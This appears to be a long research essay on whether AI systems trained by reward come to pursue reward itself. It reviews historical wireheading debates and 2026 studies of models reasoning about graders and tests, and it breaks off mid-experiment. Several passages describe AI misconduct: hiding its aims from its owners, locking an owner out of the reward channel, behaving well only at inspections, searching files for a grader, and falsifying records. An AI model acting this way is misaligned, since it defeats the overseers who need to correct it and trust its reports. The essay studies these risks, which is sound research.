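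The arithmetic is right, but the belief protects the agent only if the agent uses it to choose actions. AIXI could be certain that its makers wanted gold and would still maximize expected reward, because its equation has no term for a belief about its purpose. Tyler's agent has to choose whatever it thinks will bring gold, which makes it a planner with gold as its goal. Reward can only help it learn where gold is. In Dewey's later terms, it is a value learner with a single candidate utility function. Complete certainty is also risky, because if the designers define gold badly and the agent collects brass, no evidence can correct it.

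Welch objected that what an agent says about its goals is only more learned behaviour, and that the underlying learning hardware has one goal, to maximize reward. Tyler replied that a self-improving agent would probably use its own model of its goals to make sure that changes to itself did not damage them. His example was a person who lives for enjoyment and then adopts the goals of a religious sect. Welch was talking about what the learning process selects for, and Tyler about what the finished agent represents. If the agent plans, the goal it represents determines whether it will rewire itself now, although further learning could later change that goal.

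### Welch's trained dog

Welch agreed that people are reinforcement learners, and he thought intelligence was nothing more than reinforcement learning. He wrote that maximizing future reward is the most general way to express a goal, and that he had never seen a human goal he could not translate into it. Researchers call a similar claim the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) describe it as one of three dogmas of modern reinforcement learning and ask whether the field should keep it. The hypothesis concerns which goals a reward signal can express, so someone could accept it and still doubt that a system trained on the signal will represent the signal as its goal.

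Welch explained why people refused to press Goertzel's button by comparing them to a well-trained dog. The dog's owner puts a big pile of treats beside it, tells it to stay, and then signals it to roll over. According to Welch, the dog rolls over, although eating the treats would be far more rewarding. Many rewards have strengthened its obedience, but none has strengthened jumping at such a pile when told to stay, because the dog has never seen one. The people who heard about Goertzel's button had never felt its pleasure either, so they answered as their past had trained them to.

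Welch added that society trains women to care for others and men to grab rewards, which would account for all three answers. This explanation is weak, because he could have attributed any answer to upbringing, and three people are far too few to support a claim about men and women.

The dog is a better example, but Welch offered no experiment, and a dog that did plan might also stay put if it expected a scolding worse than missing the treats. An outcome devaluation test using the dog's usual reward could help show whether the dog was planning.

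Welch also described two mechanisms without distinguishing them. In one passage, Welch wrote that hardware in the brain predicts reward and that we feel its predictions as emotions, such as fear at the sight of a snake. This hardware shapes behaviour but does not directly make decisions, much like the critic in an actor-critic learner. In another passage, Welch wrote that people act on the brain's best estimate of future reward, based on similar past situations, which is closer to Q-learning.

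### Testing Welch's two claims

Having argued that behaviour follows past rewards, Welch predicted that any AI that fully understands itself, and can alter itself, will eventually wirehead. His two claims were roughly these:

1. What a reinforcement learner does now depends on the rewards it received in the past, and never on the reward in front of it or the reward that its reasoning predicts.
2. A reinforcement learner that fully understands itself will end up taking direct reward, even if it has never tasted any.

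He also told Tyler that a single taste of direct reward would cause instant addiction. Apart from the word "instant", this fits the first claim well, since a taste is a past reward. In Olds and Milner's original wireheading experiment, published in 1954, a rat could push a bar to send current into its brain's reward centre. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* compares this to an agent using the delusion box. But a rat can learn to push the bar because earlier pushes brought current, without understanding the wire. The ten-day learner likewise needed only two lucky successes.

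Full self-understanding is harder to reconcile with the first claim. An AI that has read its own circuit diagrams knows about a reward it has never received. If behaviour never depends on predicted reward, this knowledge should affect the AI no more than the pile of treats affected the dog. Welch connected the two claims through secondary reinforcement, in which something that has led to reward becomes rewarding itself. He argued that whenever the AI thinks about wireheading, it associates the thought with good things it has felt, and that this gradually weakens its training against wireheading.

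This could happen in a learner with a critic, if thinking counts as one of its actions and the critic rates that thought highly. But Welch had also told Tyler that a dog trained to like the sound of a clicker likes it a little less each time no treat follows. Thoughts about wireheading that never lead to wireheading should lose their appeal in the same way. If the critic gives such a thought a value of 10 and lowers that value by a tenth each time no wireheading follows, it falls below 1 after 22 thoughts, and the AI's training against wireheading might easily last longer than that.

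A world model could keep the thought attractive if the AI learns from imagined rewards, as Dreamer does. If the AI imagines the whole operation and its model predicts an enormous reward at the end, each imagined success makes the real attempt more likely. This reconciles Welch's claims, but only if he drops the word "never" from the first, because predicted reward now affects behaviour through training. The second claim also becomes narrower, covering only systems that learn from imagined reward or plan for it. A bare policy-gradient learner could receive a complete circuit diagram as an observation, but its learning rule would not use it until a real reward arrived.

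Elsewhere, Welch described a planner. He imagined an AI whose makers have put pain sensors around its processor. The AI builds a machine that will operate on it, straps itself down and presses "go", an action that has never hurt it. He also imagined a button that gives endless pleasure and harms nobody, and thought that a person who had tried it and then lost it would kill everyone else if that would get it back. A trained dog could do neither, because each requires a long series of new steps with no reward until the end.

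Welch's treatment of death has a similar problem. He thought the AI would wirehead even if it knew that this would kill it and end its rewards, because the low-level hardware that controls its behaviour is too stupid to understand death. But he also needed that hardware to learn from study alone how good wireheading would be. A short-sighted learner might register only the pleasure, but Welch gave no reason why self-knowledge would reach the hardware in one case and not the other.

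Welch did not expect wireheading to end AI. He thought societies of AIs could survive by making such buttons taboo, keeping most members ignorant of how they work, and resetting the memory of any that gave in, and that evolution would favour the societies that managed this. Tyler asked why engineers could not put evolution's solution into an algorithm. Welch also suggested training an AI to have suitable beliefs and then switching off learning in the parts of the network that hold them. That would prevent the slow retraining he feared, just as freezing the ten-day learner preserves its habits. It would not stop a planner whose frozen parts already rank futures by reward, because it needs no further training to choose the button.

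### Prime numbers on a blackboard, about 2013

A comment under a LessWrong essay of September 2013 restated the usual warning about reward buttons. In that warning, a clever enough AI has a reason to tell its owners that the button has made it moral, and it later turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry. Such an AI is a planning reward maximizer, since it hides its aims for reward it expects later.

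In a LessWrong discussion from about the same time, a commenter questioned whether training would produce such a machine. The commenter imagined an AI with a robotic arm that writes numbers on a blackboard, while an operator presses a button to reward it for primes. The AI learns a model of the arm and the chalk, a way to read numbers, and a test for primes, then chooses the arm movements that this model scores highest. Suppose that in one minute the arm can either write one prime or press the button 60 times. Pressing the button would bring 60 times as much reward, but the AI keeps writing because its model gives a score of zero to movements that put no primes on the board.

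A critic replied that the AI would still be learning. If the arm knocked the button by accident, the AI would get reward without a prime, and the learning algorithm would raise the value of what the arm had just done. The critic also expected an intelligent AI to spend some time exploring, and a self-editing one to know about the button from the start. The commenter who had proposed the example agreed about the accident, but doubted that the AI would predict a reward from the button before anything had linked the two.

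The operator's mistakes could supply that link. Suppose a tired operator takes 91 for a prime and presses the button, although 91 is 7 times 13. A test for primes would predict no reward, but a model of the operator's habits might predict one. Each such mistake is evidence that reward depends on the operator pressing the button, and an AI that can model people would learn to write 91. Its model would then include the button, although the AI would not yet be pressing the button itself.

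Better foresight could also make the AI avoid the button. If it predicts that touching the button will retrain it to press buttons, and that it will then write no more primes, its present model gives that future a low score. The commenter imagined it writing on the blackboard to ask that nobody force its arm onto the button. Welch had also assumed that the machine understands how it works, but he drew the opposite conclusion. Understanding lets a planner predict what the button does, but whether it presses the button depends on how it scores the result.

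| System | After one accidental press | After learning what the button does, without pressing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare policy-gradient learner | Presses more often | Does not change |
| Planner that scores futures by reward | Becomes more confident that pressing pays | Presses if it expects more reward that way |
| Planner that scores futures by primes, still in training | May start to score presses too | Avoids the button |
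| Planner that scores futures by primes, training over | Does not change | Ignores the button |

The AI in the example is both a reward-shaped learner and a planner. Like PlaNet, it uses a learned forecast of reward, and it leaves the button alone only because that forecast is wrong about the button. The critic sometimes meant a Q-learner that comes across the button by accident, and sometimes a planner that can predict how reward will change it and accepts any change that brings more reward.

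Another commenter expected the wrong forecast to persist. An AI that first learns to think of reward as doing what humans want would judge later ideas by that standard, and so would reject the idea of pressing the button. The commenter thought many people refuse a drip of dopamine for the same reason, but conceded that AIXI would not get stuck this way. Tyler had raised a similar possibility in 2009, when he asked whether a learner could settle permanently on a goal other than the most rewarding one.

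### The dull algorithm and the duct tape, 2014

The argument resumed in early 2014 in the comments on *Google may be trying to take over the world*, a LessWrong post about Google's purchase of Shane Legg's AI company. One commenter wrote that a learning process is generally different from the intelligence it builds. The commenter argued that programs evolved by reward and punishment would end up with goals of their own, just as evolution produced people who use birth control. A critic accepted this for evolved programs, but said that artificial neural networks act as reinforcement learners "by construction and mathematical proof".

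Proofs about policy-gradient learning, such as Williams's, concern the updates made during training. They show that training selects for reward, which the commenter had not denied, but they do not establish what a trained network represents.

The critic went on to say that a sufficiently smart learner would realize that its reward comes from the physical pressing of the button, regardless of what the human intends. It would then get a robotic arm or a foolish janitor to tape the button down, and stop anyone from removing the tape. The commenter replied that the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights is "really dull", and that the critic kept confusing it with the network. An algorithm that only adjusts weights cannot recruit a janitor, and although a trained network might be able to, it would need a reason to do so.

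The critic was describing an agent that plans to maximize reward, while the commenter was describing a learner that is shaped by reward but may plan for something else. The commenter thought that the code that adjusts the network's weights is there to get the AI started and is not really part of it, so the network should press the button only if it wants the change that reward would make to it.

Separating the algorithm from the network was right, but it does not show what the network will want. The commenter also wrote that an advanced AI that tries out actions on a world model must model the reward, and that this reward model determines which action it takes. If the reward model is accurate enough to include the button, and scores futures by how often the button is pressed, the network will behave as the critic predicted.

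The two did agree that a machine with full access to its own hardware might be less dangerous than it sounds. It could alter the memory that records its reward and the clock that measures how long the reward has lasted, and so credit itself with endless reward in a moment. It would then have no need to guard the tape. Someone else added that if every input returned the maximum reward, the machine could no longer rank its actions, so it would stop planning. The critic concluded that rogue reinforcement learners would be easy to kill.

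That may be true after the machine has tampered with its reward, but before then it can still compare plans. The ten-day machine could collect far more reward by locking its owner out than by letting the owner repair the channel. If tampering would leave it unable to plan, it could lock the owner out first. It would not need to lock anyone out if it could also fake the clock and immediately credit itself with the largest possible total. The critic's conclusion therefore holds for a machine that can tamper with both the reward and the clock, but not for one that can tamper with only the reward.

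Tomasik (2014) suggested two reasons why agents may leave their reward signals alone. Some are too dumb to know how to fake them, and others are smart enough to see that faking them would harm their current goals. He called the argument speculative and thought that experience with real AIs might prove it wrong. The second reason does not apply to a planner whose current goal is reward. A learner may also pass through a dangerous stage between the two, if it works out how to tamper before it has acquired any goal that tampering would harm. The commenter who called the algorithm dull expected the goals to come first, because the teachers would be experienced human minds and the new network would be nearly blank. The order would be reversed if an AI learned how machines work before anyone had taught it what to value.

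## Whether the disagreement was about words

In February 2014 a critic objected that learning from reward is slow, because a reward conveys much less information than an explicit instruction. Suppose a machine has to find the one correct setting among 1,024. If it is only rewarded for choosing the correct setting, it will need about 512 tries on average, but if somebody tells it the setting, it needs one. Tyler (2014) replied that a reinforcement learner usually has sensors too, so it can receive the instruction, and will follow it if following instructions has brought reward before. He thought this "seems like a debate about what 'reinforcement learning' means". He was right in this case, because the critic meant a machine that learns from rewards alone, while Tyler meant one that can also use other information.

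If the whole Friendly AI dispute were merely verbal, there would be little left to argue about. Cohnitz explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (2020) that the right response to such a dispute is to declare it over.

### Chalmers's method

In his 2011 article *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a way to tell whether a disagreement is about words. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means.

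Chalmers opens with an example from the American philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? To apply Chalmers's method, we ban the words "go round" and ask both sides to restate their claims. One side says that the man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. The other says that he is never beside or behind the squirrel, since it always faces him. Each side can accept both statements, so the dispute was wholly verbal. By contrast, if we ban "murderer" from an argument about whether O.J. Simpson was one, the parties can still disagree about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife.

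The restated disagreement has to be part of the original one. Chalmers suggests a rough check: would settling the new question either way lead reasonable parties to agree on the old one? If the replacement words are also in dispute, we ban those too. He warns that the method can fail when a language has no other words for the subject, as it might if "good" were the only moral term. That is less of a problem here, because we can describe what a machine calculates and what it will do.

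He adds that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and factual between another. A dispute can also be partly verbal. And people can agree on a sentence only because they understand it differently, which happened at least once in this debate. Goertzel and Welch both called reinforcement learners reward-seeking, but Goertzel meant that they plan for future reward, while Welch meant that past rewards had shaped their behaviour. Welch denied that his trained dog was calculating future rewards.

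### "Reinforcement learning"

The participants used the term in at least five ways.

| Writer | What the term covers | Includes AIXI? | Includes a bare policy-gradient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard | Any process that strengthens whatever scores well | Yes | Yes |
| Tyler | Learning from one or more reward signals | Yes | Yes |
| Goertzel | Planning for a future that one will rate highly when it arrives | Yes | No |
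| Loosemore | Strengthening links between stimulus and response, without thought | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky | A method inadequate for intelligence, which he did not define | Unclear | Probably |

Hibbard gave "reinforcement learning" the broadest meaning. In *Two draft papers* (2006), he described it as a formal statement of a problem that many kinds of algorithm can solve. He included evolution, because survival reinforces mutations, and science, because successful predictions reinforce theories. Yudkowsky, also in *Two draft papers*, said that what he would call reinforcement learning is not adequate for intelligence. He predicted that if he named a missing ingredient, Hibbard would say it had been part of the framework all along.

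Researchers in the field also often use the term broadly. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes a standard textbook's description of the field as considering "the whole problem of a goal-directed agent". But deciding which usage is correct would not show whether Hibbard's machine was safe.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether "reinforcement learning is adequate for intelligence", but they meant different things by "reinforcement learning". Hibbard meant that some process that strengthens what scores well can produce intelligence, as evolution and human brains show. Yudkowsky meant that some narrower method cannot. These claims are compatible. Yudkowsky knew that evolution had produced intelligent people, and Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, wrote that a tight loop of stimulus and response "has nothing to do with intelligence".

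Yudkowsky and Hibbard's disagreement over whether reinforcement emerges from reasoning or reasoning from reinforcement is also partly about words. Suppose a machine gives equal credence to two theories of the weather. Under one, the probability of rain tomorrow is 80 per cent, and under the other it is 40 per cent. It rains, and the machine's credence in the first theory rises from a half to two thirds. Yudkowsky would call this Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard, who wrote in 2004 of processes "reinforced by predictive accuracy" that learn a model of the world, could call it reinforcement. The calculation is the same under either description. Which came first in the evolution of brains is still a factual question, but we could not use the answer to predict what the machine will do.

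At least one misunderstanding was purely about words. Yudkowsky read "supervised learning" in Hibbard's 2001 paper in its usual sense, learning from labelled examples. Hibbard explained in 2006 that he had meant reinforcement by outside trainers.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky still disagree about safety when their claims are stated without the banned term, and their predictions cannot both be true under any choice of definitions. Hibbard claimed that a very capable machine will treat people well if it learns to value their long-term happiness, as judged by a process that people keep correcting. Yudkowsky claimed that such a machine would probably destroy them.

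The broad meaning also made Hibbard's position hard to test. In a footnote to his published chapter, Yudkowsky records Hibbard's objection that the tank-detecting network story does not apply to "reinforcement learning in general". If the term covers every process that strengthens what scores well, then of course some of those processes avoid the network's mistake, but Hibbard still had to show that his machine would be one of them. Yudkowsky complained that he could equally claim that Friendly AI requires only a computer program, and leave the choice of program as a detail.

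Goertzel and Tyler, by contrast, had no need to disagree, because they were using "reinforcement learning" in two senses. Chalmers suggests replacing a contested term with two numbered ones. Let RL₁ be planning for futures that one will rate highly, and RL₂ be learning from reward signals. Goertzel said that RL₁ systems are prone to wireheading, and Tyler agreed that systems fitting that definition will wirehead. Tyler said that people are RL₂ systems, while Goertzel denied only that they are RL₁ systems.

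Another participant in the Usenet thread mocked Tyler's proposal by defining reinforcement learners as systems that learn by watching Tyler's silly videos. The joke is fair in that anyone may define a term as they like, but a definition doesn't change what a machine does. Tyler and Welch's dispute was about machines, since both meant RL₂ and still disagreed about whether an RL₂ system that fully understands itself must end up wireheading.

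### "Goal"

Welch said that maximizing reward is a reinforcement learner's only prime goal. Tyler replied that the learner might conclude that its goal was something else, such as gold. "Goal" can mean a target that a system represents, a pattern that predicts its behaviour, or whatever its training selected for.

Stated without the disputed word, Welch's claim is that the learning hardware keeps changing the machine's behaviour in whatever direction has brought more reward. Tyler's claim is that the finished machine may choose its actions by how much gold it expects from them. Both can be true of the same machine. As long as every nugget brings a point of reward, an observer can predict the machine's behaviour equally well by assuming that it seeks gold or that it seeks reward.

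They do disagree about what the machine would do once it could get reward without gold. If it read its own circuit diagram and found a switch that adds points, Welch expected it to use the switch eventually, while Tyler thought a machine built to pursue gold would not.

The word "goal" made Welch's prediction look easier to establish than it was. The machine learns from the diagram that reward shaped its behaviour, but it may not then start to choose actions for the sake of reward. Calling reward the machine's "real goal" makes it seem to follow that a machine that learns the truth about itself will pursue reward. Tyler noticed this gap and told Welch that he seemed to be assuming what he was trying to prove.

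Hibbard and Yudkowsky were closer on goals than their tone suggested. Hibbard pointed out that by reinforcement learning he meant only the separation of an AI's motives from its means, and that Yudkowsky made the same separation. A summary of *Creating Friendly AI* supports this, as it describes friendliness as the single top-level goal.

They differed over who or what should be able to change the top level. Yudkowsky (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, wanted an AI that understands moral failure and improvement, rather than "a morality frozen in time". Hibbard also expected an AI's values to change, along with those of the people it served. But Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, objected to relying on the AI's reflection to derive them. He thought designers should control safety through the AI's initial values and require only that its reasoning be accurate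 and efficient. Even without the words "goal", "value" and "moral", designers would still have to choose whether a machine should revise the standard by which it ranks outcomes after reasoning about where that standard came from.

The choice between "reward" and "utility" can mark a difference in what an agent does, so a dispute over the two words can also be dismissed as verbal too quickly. Tyler wrote in 2014 that it makes little theoretical difference whether the number that measures how well things are going comes from the environment or from a utility function inside the agent. He thought most of the argument about this was hot air. He was right about functions that score only what the agent observes, but Hibbard's 2012 agent scores a model of the world, so it gains nothing by faking what it sees.

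### "Intelligence"

Hibbard thought it contradictory to imagine a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. Yudkowsky answered that AI researchers tend to judge how stupid a system is by how far it departs from what they want, and admitted that he had made this mistake for some years. In his view, a machine that counts smiley faces as happy people seems stupid only when judged by what its programmers wanted.

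If we ban "intelligent", "stupid" and "recognize", the disagreement separates into three claims about a very capable machine:

1. It can detect the difference between a smiley face and a human face.
2. It can predict that people would not count the smiley face as a happy person.
3. Its own scoring of outcomes will not count the smiley face as a happy person either.

Yudkowsky explicitly accepted the first claim, and he could have accepted the second without weakening his argument. Hibbard accepted all three and treated the third as a consequence of the machine's intelligence, but Yudkowsky denied that it follows. Their disagreement is about how a learned standard extends to new cases and doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "intelligence".

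Hibbard and Yudkowsky carried out part of Chalmers's test themselves. Hibbard had asked Yudkowsky to consider a machine that recognizes humans and their emotions as accurately as any human does. Yudkowsky objected that "recognize" makes the answer sound like a feature of the data, and suggested "classify in the same way humans do". Hibbard agreed that this wording was better, but they still disagreed about whether the machine would do it.

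Restating Hibbard's argument from human agreement without the word "intelligent" exposes a weakness. The argument becomes that people learn to sort things alike, so a machine that predicts and plans better than they do will also learn to sort things as they do, given enough correction. That may be true, but it needs evidence about how such machines learn.

Hibbard also wrote of a system built by reinforcement, "If it isn't intelligent, it isn't a threat." If "intelligent" includes classifying things as people do, this would mean that no machine can gain great power while classifying some things very differently, which is the point in dispute. Welch similarly defined true intelligence as reinforcement learning and called anything else "just another chess program". But a machine that could shut down a power grid would be just as dangerous if it didn't meet his definition.

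Loosemore made the opposite complaint, that the doomsday stories rely on a "strange definition of 'intelligence'". But his charge that such machines contradict themselves depends on whether a planner that treats its forecasts as fallible must also treat its standard for ranking them as fallible, which does not depend on how the word is defined either.

### How much was verbal?

Those who think the dispute was mostly verbal can point out that the parties often rejected positions nobody held. In May 2003 Yudkowsky listed six assumptions he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected them all "due to a different model of AI". They included the claims that AIs merely amplify their users' short-term goals, that no AI will rapidly improve itself, and that AI morality is an easy problem. Hibbard replied that he had never said "short-term", asked where the second assumption had come from,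 and denied calling safe AI easy. He also agreed that young AIs should have limited access to senses and actions, which was close to Yudkowsky's view.

By 2006 Hibbard and Yudkowsky were partly arguing over texts that neither would defend. Hibbard had given up hard-wired recognition of happiness. Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of Bayesian theory. Both had in mind agents that plan. On this reading, Hibbard called the whole machine a reinforcement learner, while Yudkowsky used the term only for an inadequate part of it, and this difference in naming caused much of the heat in their argument.

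Yudkowsky provided the best argument that the disagreement was substantive. He told Hibbard that their different models of intelligence also caused their disagreement about friendliness, and that he honestly disagreed about "what reinforcement systems do and what happens in practice" when people use them. Hibbard had agreed three years earlier that they had different models of AI. Yudkowsky also said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal", which he would have had no reason to do if they differed only in vocabulary. Hibbard answered that such a ban would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

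Even their choice of definitions may have reflected a difference about facts. Hibbard wrote that he did not need to specify an algorithm to argue that a machine's reinforcement values are the right place to protect people. This assumes that safety depends mainly on what the machine is rewarded for, and much less on how it learns and chooses. A broad term suits someone who believes this. The ten-day machine rewarded for kindness is a counterexample to the assumption, because a planner and a policy-gradient learner with the same rewards may behave differently once they can reach the reward channel.

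The dispute was therefore partly about words. The argument about whether reinforcement learning is adequate for intelligence was almost entirely verbal, and so was the one between Goertzel and Tyler about wireheading. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's argument about smiley faces was mostly about what a machine would do, although the words "stupid" and "recognize" made this harder to see. Agreeing on definitions would not have resolved their main disagreement. But not all of their dispute was substantive, because some of the views that Yudkowsky attacked in 2003 were not Hibbard's.

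### The questions that remain

Four questions can be stated without any of the three words.

| Question | One expectation | The other |
|---|---|---|
| As learners trained on reward become more capable, do they come to choose actions for the reward they predict? | Welch: those that fully understand themselves end up taking direct reward | Tyler: not if their makers give them another aim |
| Do standards learned from examples extend to new cases as people would wish? | Hibbard: yes, where people clearly agree and go on correcting the machine | Yudkowsky: not without further information about what people meant |
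| Can people learn how to make powerful machines safe by watching weaker ones? | Goertzel: probably, though they might also need a theory | Yudkowsky: not reliably, because some errors stay hidden until too late |
| Can anyone prove that a capable learning machine will keep certain properties forever? | Hibbard: no | Yudkowsky: it should be the aim, as Hibbard understood him |

Welch's prediction does not quite match the first question, because he also said that behaviour never depends on predicted reward. An outcome devaluation test, adapted from the rat experiment, would give more direct evidence on that question.

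The first two questions can have different answers. A machine that never plans for reward might still learn a standard that counts smiley faces as people. Another might learn to sort faces exactly as people do, but use that knowledge only to obtain reward.

The third depends heavily on speed. Goertzel wrote in May 2003 that the key division was between people who thought a "hard takeoff" reasonably likely and those who expected a soft one, in which AI arrives gradually (quoted in Hibbard, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, 2003). Suppose a machine's mistake about smiley faces first shows when it can make only a few, and its makers inspect it once a month. They have about 24 chances to notice if the machine takes two years from that point to become too powerful to correct, but probably none if it takes two days. A slow rise gives them less protection against a planner that understands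 the inspections and hides its aims, because it would plan to behave well at all 24.

The fourth question was about method as well as mathematics. Hibbard doubted that proofs could be reconciled with effective learning, which he thought tends to rely on things like genetic mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". He thought making a machine "more likely" to be friendly was about the best anyone could do. If he was right, its makers would have to decide how much risk to accept, and the size of that risk would depend largely on the answers to the other three questions.

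## Whether learners shaped by reward come to plan for it

Welch predicted in 2009 that a learner that fully understands itself will end up taking its reward directly. Nobody in the debate had a capable trained network to test this prediction on. Researchers now have many, but the claim that a network "plans for reward" contains three separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

Suppose the makers of the heating controller replace its table with a large network and train it on the same reward. The network may plan, meaning that it predicts what a heating schedule will do before choosing one. It may represent reward, meaning that some pattern of activity inside it tracks the score. It may also pursue reward as an end, meaning that it chooses schedules for the sake of the score even when the family is cold. But a network that represents reward might use the score only as evidence of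 what the family likes, without pursuing it as an end.

### Planning in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a walled 8-by-8 grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so looking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game over 250 million steps. Its designers did not build in a world model, but they gave it a memory and three rounds of internal computation per move.

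The researchers counted an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe took 32 numbers from the network's memory and predicted whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the player would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than similar probes that were given only the board.

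The readings for the whole board traced routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network began with a shorter route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first proved impossible. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the readings predicted its later moves more accurately.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Then they added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. Doing this in the network's last layer made it walk the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and push the box along the long route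 in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar size did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of cases.

So training can produce a planner that nobody designed, at least in this game. The researchers found similar signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. They also didn't look for predicted reward. The plans they found concern boxes and squares. As with Tyler's gold collector, normal play doesn't show whether the network's goal is to put boxes on targets or to get the reward for doing so, because both goals lead to the same moves.

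### A proof that general agents contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result about any agent that can pursue many different goals. The agent receives a goal such as "reach the store, then the workshop, then the gate". The depth $n$ is the largest number of stages in such a goal that the agent can handle. The failure rate $\delta$ compares it with the best possible agent, so at $\delta=0.1$ it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often. Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can work out an estimate $\hat P$ with a limited error:

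$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a probability of one half and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points at a depth of 101 and below 1 point at a depth of 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent choices between incompatible goals. Suppose a robot must choose in advance between two goals, that a stiff door opens on at least seven of its next ten pushes or that it opens on at most six. If the robot chooses "at least seven", it acts as though the door opens at least about two-thirds of the time. Repeating the choice with other cutoffs narrows the estimate.

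The theorem applies only to worlds with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed rules under which the agent can get from any state to any other. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. But they proved that nothing can be learned about the probabilities from agents that aim only at the very next state, even if those agents perform perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover the table-based heating controller either, since it has only one task.

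Richens and colleagues state that they proved the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Their environments also have no reward function. An agent might predict rooms and doors very well and know nothing about its reward channel if its goals never involved the channel. Even if its goals did involve the channel, the theorem allows large relative errors about rare events. At a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the estimate for a one-in-a-thousand event could be off by almost five in a thousand. A way of tampering that hardly ever works could easily be missing from the model.

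### Turner's claim and the reply

Turner claimed in *Reward is not the optimization target* that policy-gradient training will not generally produce agents whose main aim is reward. He argued that reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it, and that these are mostly about the task. He expected that a clever agent that had come to care about its task would not press its reward button, because pressing it would change what the agent cares about.

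The main reply came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is true by construction for methods that choose actions by predicted reward, such as Q-learning, but for a policy-gradient learner it depends on what the network has learned.

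Turner's argument is harder to make for language models than for the robots he had in mind. He described one way training could produce a reward seeker. If a person already thinks "this pizza will be so rewarding" before each bite, the pleasure strengthens that thought, and the person gradually comes to act for reward. He doubted that early thoughts would usually take this form, but noted that he had not yet analysed systems that begin as language models. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and tests before its first reward, so thoughts about reward are available for training to strengthen.

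### Models that reason about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The checkpoints came from a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before any safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automatic program, scores the model's outputs.

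The researchers used "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. An automated monitor detected it more often as training went on, both in tests of ability and in tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In the second kind, which o3 had not trained on, the share of its answers saying it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also increased on a task where reasoning length hardly changed. Later checkpoints also searched their available files for a grader more often.

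Safety training had mixed effects. On a task that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent at the late checkpoint to 2.7 per cent in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. For the first task, the researchers could not tell whether o3 had stopped thinking about graders or only stopped writing about them. The transcripts are also hard to interpret, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is sceptical of what they show.

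Researchers can also look inside a network for signs that it plans for reward. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the safety report on a model released that June, the model reasons about being graded at a significant rate and does not always put this into words. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the evidence from inside the model. Using probes, Anthropic found that Fable 5 represents training tasks differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When the researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is good evidence that the model represents its grader and uses that representation.

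But a model can use information about a grader without wanting a high grade. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* tested Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model. The researchers found how the model's internal state differed between "a script will verify your answer" and "a human will evaluate your answer", then pushed that state towards the script version. The model became more willing to take a lethal action in a fictional scenario. It is hard to see why a script would reward that, and the researchers suspect that thoughts of automated grading bring out a more ruthless character in general.

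A commenter repeated part of the experiment with a control. The lethal-action rate was 14 per cent under strong steering towards the human evaluator and 84 per cent under strong steering towards the script. Steering equally strongly along a random direction gave 54 per cent one way and 36 per cent the other, so some of the change may come simply from disturbing the network.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

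Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. They made two copies of each o3 checkpoint and trained both on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and in the other's these preferences are swapped. The documents never showed an AI acting on either preference. The researchers kept the claims out of the prompt, where a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

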